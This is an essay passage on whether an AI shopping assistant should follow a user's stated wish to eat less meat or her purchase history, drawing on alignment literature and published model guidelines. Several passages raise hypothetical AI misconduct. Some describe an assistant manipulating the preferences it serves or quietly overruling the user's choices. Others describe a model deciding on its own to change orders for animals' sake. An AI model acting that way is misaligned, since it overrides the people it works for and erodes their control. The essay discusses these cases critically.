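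The system can treat Ruth's answer as evidence rather than as the truth, and include it in the same calculation as her orders. Suppose the system asks on Sunday which dish she would like on Friday. The present-biased Ruth would say "the chilli" 90% of the time, while the contented and impatient Ruths would say it 45% of the time, because they like to sound responsible. Hearing "the chilli" then favors present bias by 2 to 1 over either rival. An advance order is stronger evidence against the contented Ruth, at 8.6 to 1, but weaker evidence against the impatient one, at 1.1 to 1. These percentages are invented, and to find the real ones, researchers would have to compare what many people say with what they later do and how they feel about it.

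Chen and colleagues' result is about enjoyment, and Ruth's enjoyment of burgers was never in much doubt. She could probably predict how many stars she would give Friday's burger. Whether she will be glad next year that she ordered it, and which of her desires she wants to act on, are different questions, and film ratings don't show how well people can answer them.

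## Whether an AI system should let endorsement outrank choice

Suppose an AI assistant orders Ruth's groceries every week. It can see her purchases from the past two years, with beef in nearly every basket, and a message from Monday in which she says she wants to eat less meat. The delivery slot closes on Thursday night, so the assistant has to order something by then, even if nobody has worked out which of her desires she endorses.

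Her wish to eat less meat could be firm, meaning that she would stand by it after thinking calmly but keeps failing to act on it. It could also be idle, meaning that she would like to eat less meat, other things being equal, but would still prefer the beef however much she reflected.

### Four ways to fill the basket

| Policy | What goes wrong if the wish is firm | What goes wrong if the wish is idle |
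|---|---|---|
| Repeat her purchases | Beef arrives every week, and she eats it and regrets it | Nothing |
| Follow her wish | The assistant may misjudge how much less she meant, or which meat | She gets lentils she didn't want and buys a burger on the way home |
| Ask, and offer a commitment she can revoke | She may decline because she feels sure of herself, or revoke it when she is hungry | She may accept to sound responsible, and then has to undo it |
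| Weigh both | Two years of receipts may swamp one message | She loses some of her beef because of a passing remark |

Repeating Ruth's purchases gets worse over time. Once the assistant fills the basket, next month's records consist of its own orders, and beef that Ruth forgot to remove counts as further evidence that she likes it.

To follow her wish, the assistant has to guess what she meant. Replacing beef with chicken would probably suit Anna and most of the British people who intended to cut down on meat in 2021, but not Ruth if she cares about chickens too.

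Weighing both endorsement and choice may suit meat reducers particularly well. If Ruth usually eats beef at four dinners a week and the assistant splits the difference between that and none, it orders enough for two, which gives her the reduction she asked for. Under the same policy, someone who wanted to give up beef entirely would still get enough for two dinners a week.

Suppose that buying the beef when Ruth's wish is firm causes her regret equivalent to losing £6, and that leaving it out when her wish is idle loses her £3 worth of enjoyment. If the assistant thinks the wish is firm with probability *p*, her average loss is £6 × *p* if it repeats her purchases and £3 × (1 − *p*) if it follows her wish. Following the wish is better whenever *p* is above one third.

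Suppose also that a question costs her £0.50 in time and annoyance. If her answer always showed whether her wish was firm, asking would be better than either policy whenever *p* was between about 8% and 83%. But people with idle wishes may give the same answer as people with firm ones. If *p* is 50%, and people say "buy less meat" 90% of the time when their wish is firm and 45% of the time when it is idle, then asking and doing as she says costs about £1.48 on average. This is barely better than following the wish without asking, which costs £1.50.

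This is a reason to attach a commitment to the question. The assistant could offer to leave out beef for a month and to make Ruth wait a day if she wants to add it back. Someone with an idle wish has less reason to accept that offer than to say yes to a question. A refusal would still be hard to interpret, because the grocery customers who most needed a binding order often declined it.

The £6 is the most questionable number, and it doesn't come from Ruth's receipts. A designer who thinks her regret about cows is serious might set it at £20, and the assistant would then follow her wish whenever *p* was above 13%. A designer who thinks the regret is silly might set it at £1, and the assistant, with the same evidence about Ruth, would keep buying beef unless *p* was above 75%.

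### Why her purchases aren't enough

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) distinguished six things that an AI system could follow. A system that shops for groceries would buy different food depending on which of the six it followed.

| What the system follows | What it would order for Ruth |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Slightly less meat than last week, since "less" literally requires no more than that |
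| Expressed intentions | The amount and kind of meat she had in mind when she wrote the message |
| Revealed preferences | Beef, as usual |
| Informed preferences | What she would choose if she were rational and knew the facts |
| Interests | Whatever is objectively best for her |
| Values | What it morally ought to order, as she or her society defines this |

Gabriel sees advantages in revealed preferences. The data are available, economists have studied the approach thoroughly, and a system that used it could react quickly to new situations. But he doubts that these preferences have any authority over what an AI system ought to do. People sometimes choose things that harm them because they don't know the effects, are addicted, or discount the future steeply. They also have preferences about how other people should live, and some of these are malicious.

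Preferences also adapt to hardship. Gabriel quotes Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities may become reconciled to having little. Grocery purchases can therefore understate someone's taste for meat as well as overstate it. An assistant that learned its user's preferences during two years when she couldn't afford beef could keep ordering beans after she got a raise.

In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) makes a complaint about recommender systems that is directly relevant to Ruth. He reproduces a simplified formula for ranking social media posts, in which a predicted share counts ten times as much as a predicted like. The formula subtracts points for clickbait and fake accounts but has no term for whether the user wants to be someone who watches these posts.

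Brown imagines stopping at a video for twelve seconds. He may have enjoyed it, hated it, or had his eye caught by it even though he thinks such videos are a waste of time. Or his spouse may have started talking to him, and he wasn't watching at all. In each case, the platform records the same twelve seconds and shows him more videos of that kind. Drawing on Sen, Brown concludes that recommenders which rely on such signals frustrate people's second-order desires by design. A system that served these desires would almost certainly have to ask people what they want it to recommend.

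He cites an experiment by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song in which people could set limits on their phone use that they couldn't easily override. Although nobody paid them to, 78% set binding limits and were still using them in the final weeks. Over twelve weeks, screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%.

This is evidence against Robert Sugden's view that people who want others to hold them to their plans are exceptions. Most participants in this experiment wanted to be held to their plans, and still wanted it after experiencing it. But people who join a study of phone use may be unusually keen to cut down. The participants were also restricting their own pleasure for their own benefit, whereas Ruth would be giving up beef for the sake of cows.

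Brown goes further and says that second-order desires make up who we really are. That would make Leah's eating disorder her real self, and the experiments on true selves also give us reason to be wary. Brown's practical advice doesn't depend on this claim, because an assistant can ask Ruth what she wants it to suggest without deciding which of her desires reflect her real self.

He also thinks recommendations can help people understand themselves if they know why they are seeing them. In one example, Farah, a progressive Muslim, keeps seeing posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she behaves like one and sees less of her relatives. But the platform may have chosen the posts because of her neighborhood. Ruth could make a similar mistake if her assistant kept suggesting steak. She might decide she was a hopeless case, when the shop was promoting steak to everyone in her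 postcode.

### What she would want if she knew more

If Ruth's purchases are unreliable evidence, the assistant could try to work out what she would want under better conditions. Gabriel notes that this requires a filter between what people do and what the system infers, so the method no longer rests on observation alone. The method also leaves harmful aims in place, because a person can be perfectly rational and well informed and still want to hurt somebody.

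The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an ambitious version in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He suggested that an AI far more capable than people should act on what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster, and were more the people we wished we were. The last condition gives second-order desires a direct role. If Ruth wishes she cared more about cows and less about burgers, the extrapolated version of her would.

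"Coherent" means that the AI acts where these extrapolated wishes agree. We can apply this to one person by imagining different ways she could learn more. Ruth might spend a month on a dairy farm, a winter eating lentils, or a year reading about animal minds. If she ended up wanting less beef every time, the assistant would have a good reason to order less. If the farm put her off beef but the winter put her off lentils, the assistant would have no clear wish to act on.

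In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed machines that aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from human behavior. The uncertainty is essential because it gives the machine a reason to ask questions and accept correction. On this approach, Ruth's message and her receipts are both evidence of what she prefers, but neither is conclusive.

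Russell also worried that a machine might find it easier to change people's preferences than to satisfy them. He suggested considering people's preferences about their own preferences, especially about which ways of changing them are acceptable. Ruth might welcome a good recipe for chilli but object to a stream of slaughterhouse footage. Anna might accept the recipe too, but not an attempt to put her off meat.

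On this view, Ruth's second-order preferences limit how the assistant may change her tastes, but leave open what it should order this Thursday. This is a narrower role than outranking her choices. It also helps with a problem in Kanwal and Tran's limit on AI influence, which treats a change Ruth asks for the same as one the assistant causes by wearing her down. Her preferences about change would distinguish the two, at least until the assistant began to influence those preferences too.

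### The standards of a good assistant

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target, because people construct them from their reasons and values, often differently in different contexts. When Ruth's preferences on Monday and Friday conflict, it is unclear what aligning a system with them would mean. The paper proposes that a general-purpose assistant instead follow the standards of a good assistant, which everyone with a stake in the matter should negotiate and agree on.

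A human assistant who did Ruth's shopping would have heard what she said on Monday. If he was good at his job, he would ask whether she still wanted the mince this week, rather than silently dropping it or buying the usual pack as if she had never spoken. He could do this without any theory about which of her desires was authoritative, which is an advantage of looking to his role for guidance.

But people disagree about the role too. A supermarket manager may think a good assistant keeps customers happy with what they already buy, while a doctor may think it should mention cholesterol. Even people who agree that it should remind Ruth of her wish may disagree about whether to do so once or every week. Some will want more reminders because they want people to eat less meat.

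In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) propose "thick models of value" to record more of what people care about. They argue that preferences mix values with impulse purchases, social pressure and addiction. Like de Font-Reaulx, they object that a preference ranking leaves out people's reasons.

One method treats values as the criteria people pay attention to when they choose, excluding those that are only a means to something else. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as what a chatbot should say to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some participants began by saying that she shouldn't have one because the Bible forbids it. On reflection, they paid attention to things like whether she could consult mentors with more life experience.

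In Ruth's case, an interview could lead the assistant to order groceries it would not have chosen from her receipts or her message. She might start by saying "less meat" and then realize that her main concern is whether the cow had a decent life. The assistant could then order a little beef from a farm she trusts. Or she might realize that she enjoys Fridays mostly because she eats with other people, in which case the beef at home matters less than she thought.

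In the abortion example, participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by following one value instead of another. Edelman and colleagues report that 89% of a representative sample of Americans thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. That is encouraging for a public decision, but if other people judge whether Ruth would become wiser by caring more about cows, their opinions of meat will affect the answer.

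Edelman and colleagues warn that an assistant that serves people's expressed wants will reinforce momentary impulses they would later reject. They also warn that one that infers people's "true" values without principled limits "may project arbitrary interpretations onto user behavior". They add that when a system suggests an option and the user accepts it, nobody can easily tell afterwards whose idea it was. Armstrong's worry that long conversations create new preferences applies to these interviews too. Thick models don't obviously prevent this, and Edelman and colleagues say the approach is still mostly theoretical.

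### Paternalism, manipulation and designers' opinions of meat

An assistant that leaves out the beef because it predicts that Ruth will regret eating it is being paternalistic, since it overrules her for her own good. The charge is weaker if she asked it to leave the beef out, and then depends largely on how easily she can reverse that request. If she can restore the beef with one tap, she loses almost nothing. If she can't restore it at all, the assistant is holding her to what she asked for on Monday, even if she wants beef on Thursday. A one-day delay that she chose in advance falls between these two cases.

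The charge also fits Anna's case better than Ruth's. Ruth asked for less beef out of concern for the cows, so an assistant that holds her to it is acting more like a friend reminding her of a promise than like a parent.

An assistant that ignores her message and buys the beef because she always gives in can also be presumptuous, since it assumes it knows her better than she knows herself.

Manipulation is harder to guard against, because an assistant that talks to Ruth every day can change the wish it is supposed to serve. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with the company's Claude models for signs that AI undermines people's judgment about their beliefs, values or actions. The potential for AI to do this appears to be increasing.

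People's use of chatbots can resemble Ruth's meat eating. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) studied how people hand personal questions over to chatbots, such as whether to quit a job or stay in a relationship. In 68,000 public prompts, this practice became more common between 2023 and 2026 and was more common among younger users. The paper also analyzed 140,000 prompts donated by 52 people, who were often unaware of how much they relied on AI in this way and were dissatisfied when they saw the analysis.

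The group was small, and seeing such an analysis might make anyone uneasy. But if people don't endorse how much they rely on AI, Ruth's habit of accepting her assistant's suggestions is weak evidence that she agrees with them. The problem is worse if a supermarket runs the assistant and earns more from steak than from lentils. As Aaltola said of nudges, the meat industry can use the same methods as its critics.

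Designers can also impose their opinions without meaning to. They can check for this by reversing the wish. Tom thinks he should eat more beef but can't bring himself to. He tells his assistant that he wants more red meat, but his receipts show none. If the designers want the assistant to treat Ruth's message as her considered judgment but gently ask Tom whether he has thought about his, they are relying on their own view of meat. An assistant that followed only stated wishes would send Tom a steak every week that he would throw away.

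The suffering of cows may be a reason to help Ruth and not Tom, but it doesn't show that Ruth's wish reflects her values any better than Tom's reflects his.

### What developers tell their models to do

Developers have begun to publish guidance on such conflicts. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) list five things that Claude should attend to in order to be helpful. In Ruth's case they might be:

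- **Immediate desires:** she wants groceries by the weekend.
- **Final goals:** she may want to eat less meat.
- **Background standards:** dinner should be cheap and quick to cook, though she may never say so.
- **Autonomy:** what she eats is her decision.
- **Wellbeing:** her long-term flourishing matters as well as what she wants now.

Claude is supposed to balance what people endorse against what they choose without using a formula. It should read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, not assume too much about what someone "really" wants, and ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Askell and colleagues want it to care about people's long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic, and they describe moralizing as disrespectful.

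The constitution uses endorsement as a test for reliance on Claude, which is acceptable if the person relying on it would approve of doing so after thinking it over. A user who requests code, for example, may be happy never to learn how to write it, and can rely on Claude for it. This isn't a general rule that endorsed desires should outrank choices.

Askell and colleagues add that the situation is different if the person has said that she wants to improve her own abilities. Someone who says she wants to learn to program but keeps asking for finished code is a lot like Ruth. Under the constitution, her stated wish is a reason for Claude not to simply keep giving her what she asks for. Claude has to judge how much weight to give that wish against today's request.

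On October 29, 2026, OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand people's intentions and values to act well when their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new part of the Spec covers how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. Two years of receipts would presumably count as such context.

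The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the most relevant passage in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). The Spec rejects a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants, because that would replace the person's judgment with its own. But it also says the model should consider how people might respond to new information or a chance to think. They might regret sending an angry email, for example, or see that a harder choice fits their deeper commitments. The model can raise such points, but it must not treat its prediction of what someone will eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

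Under this guidance, an assistant could remind Ruth of Monday's message when she asks for mince. If she still wants it, the assistant should buy it rather than quietly order lentils because an ideal Ruth would have wanted them. The Spec therefore gives extrapolated wishes little role in ordinary shopping.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Ruth's groceries are a fairly difficult case, because she may not be there to ask. She may also ignore a question about mince, as MovieLens members ignored nearly all the questions they were sent. The assistant could ask her once for a standing rule, such as "If I don't answer, leave out the beef." Such a rule would be close to what Bratman calls a policy. It would also let Ruth, rather than the designers, choose the default.

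Researchers could test the four policies by randomly assigning them to people who say they want to eat less meat. They would have to record what people ate as well as what the assistant ordered, because a participant like Ruth could buy a burger on the way home. The trial would also need to last months, since the effects of earlier kinds of help tended to fade. At the end, the researchers could ask participants which policy they wanted to keep. Their answers would be more informative than at the start, because they would have lived with one of the policies.

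### Ruth's wishes and the cows' interests

Under all four policies, the cows matter only as far as Ruth cares about them. If she stops caring, her assistant will go on ordering beef, though the cows suffer as much as before. That may be acceptable in an assistant that works for one person. Developers face the separate question of what concern for animals, if any, they should build into AI systems themselves, especially systems that act for millions of people or have a great deal of power.

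Giving priority to endorsed wishes would help animals only a little. About one in ten British meat eaters intends to cut down within a month and gives animals as a reason. Even if every grocery assistant helped these people perfectly, the assistants would still order the usual beef for nearly everyone else.

Gabriel asks whether only human interests should count. He thinks a system guided by moral principles could take animals' welfare into account directly. He mentions John Stuart Mill's principle that people should be free to act as they wish unless they harm another person. If that principle also protected cows, people would have very little freedom to eat beef. But Gabriel also asks who has the right to choose the principles, given that people disagree deeply about them.

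OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, which came out before the October update, says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and not one that its models should pursue autonomously. The models should instead follow a chain of instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. By the same reasoning, a model shouldn't decide on its own to change people's groceries to benefit cows.

In a 2023 criticism of Yudkowsky's proposal, the philosopher Adrià Moret argued that this kind of dependence on human concern becomes dangerous when an AI is powerful enough to shape the future. If an AI acts on the extrapolated wishes of humans alone, the fate of animals, and of any digital minds that can suffer, depends on how much those humans turn out to care. If they care too little, the AI could allow suffering on an enormous scale. Moret therefore proposed "Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition",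 which would extrapolate the wishes of all sentient beings and count them directly.

Yudkowsky wanted to include all of humanity, not just the programmers, partly because it would be unfair for a few people to impose their wishes on everybody else. Moret thinks the same reasoning applies to animals, since the AI would affect them too.

Yudkowsky has replied to the suggestion that animals should be included by arguing that people who care about animals can use their own share of influence over the outcome to protect them. He argues that if designers protected animals from the start, they would be taking sides against people who disagree, which could start a fight over whose values to build in. This is a serious point about keeping the peace among humans, but the animals have no share of influence. Few of us would accept children's protection depending on how many adults chose to use their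 influence for it.

It is also hard to say what a cow would want if she knew more and thought faster, because a cow who understood farming and could plan for next year would hardly be a cow any more. Defenders of Moret's proposal can reply that babies raise a similar problem, and that we can be confident a cow has an interest in not suffering without imagining her as more intelligent. A modest version of the proposal may need only that interest. A stronger version, which gave every sentient being an equal say, might let the interests of fish and insects decide most questions because there are so many of them.

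Legitimacy is also a problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the standards for AI systems to come from agreement among everyone with a stake, but cows have a stake and can't negotiate. Humans could represent them, though the cows would then depend on human concern again. They would probably still be better off, because a representative with a duty to speak for cows is less likely to forget them than a shopper who craves burgers.

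A system could give animals some weight without deceiving the people it works for. Askell and colleagues say that when Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other person without representing that person's interests. Ruth's assistant could treat the cow similarly. It could tell Ruth how the cow had lived if she asked, and then order what she decided on.
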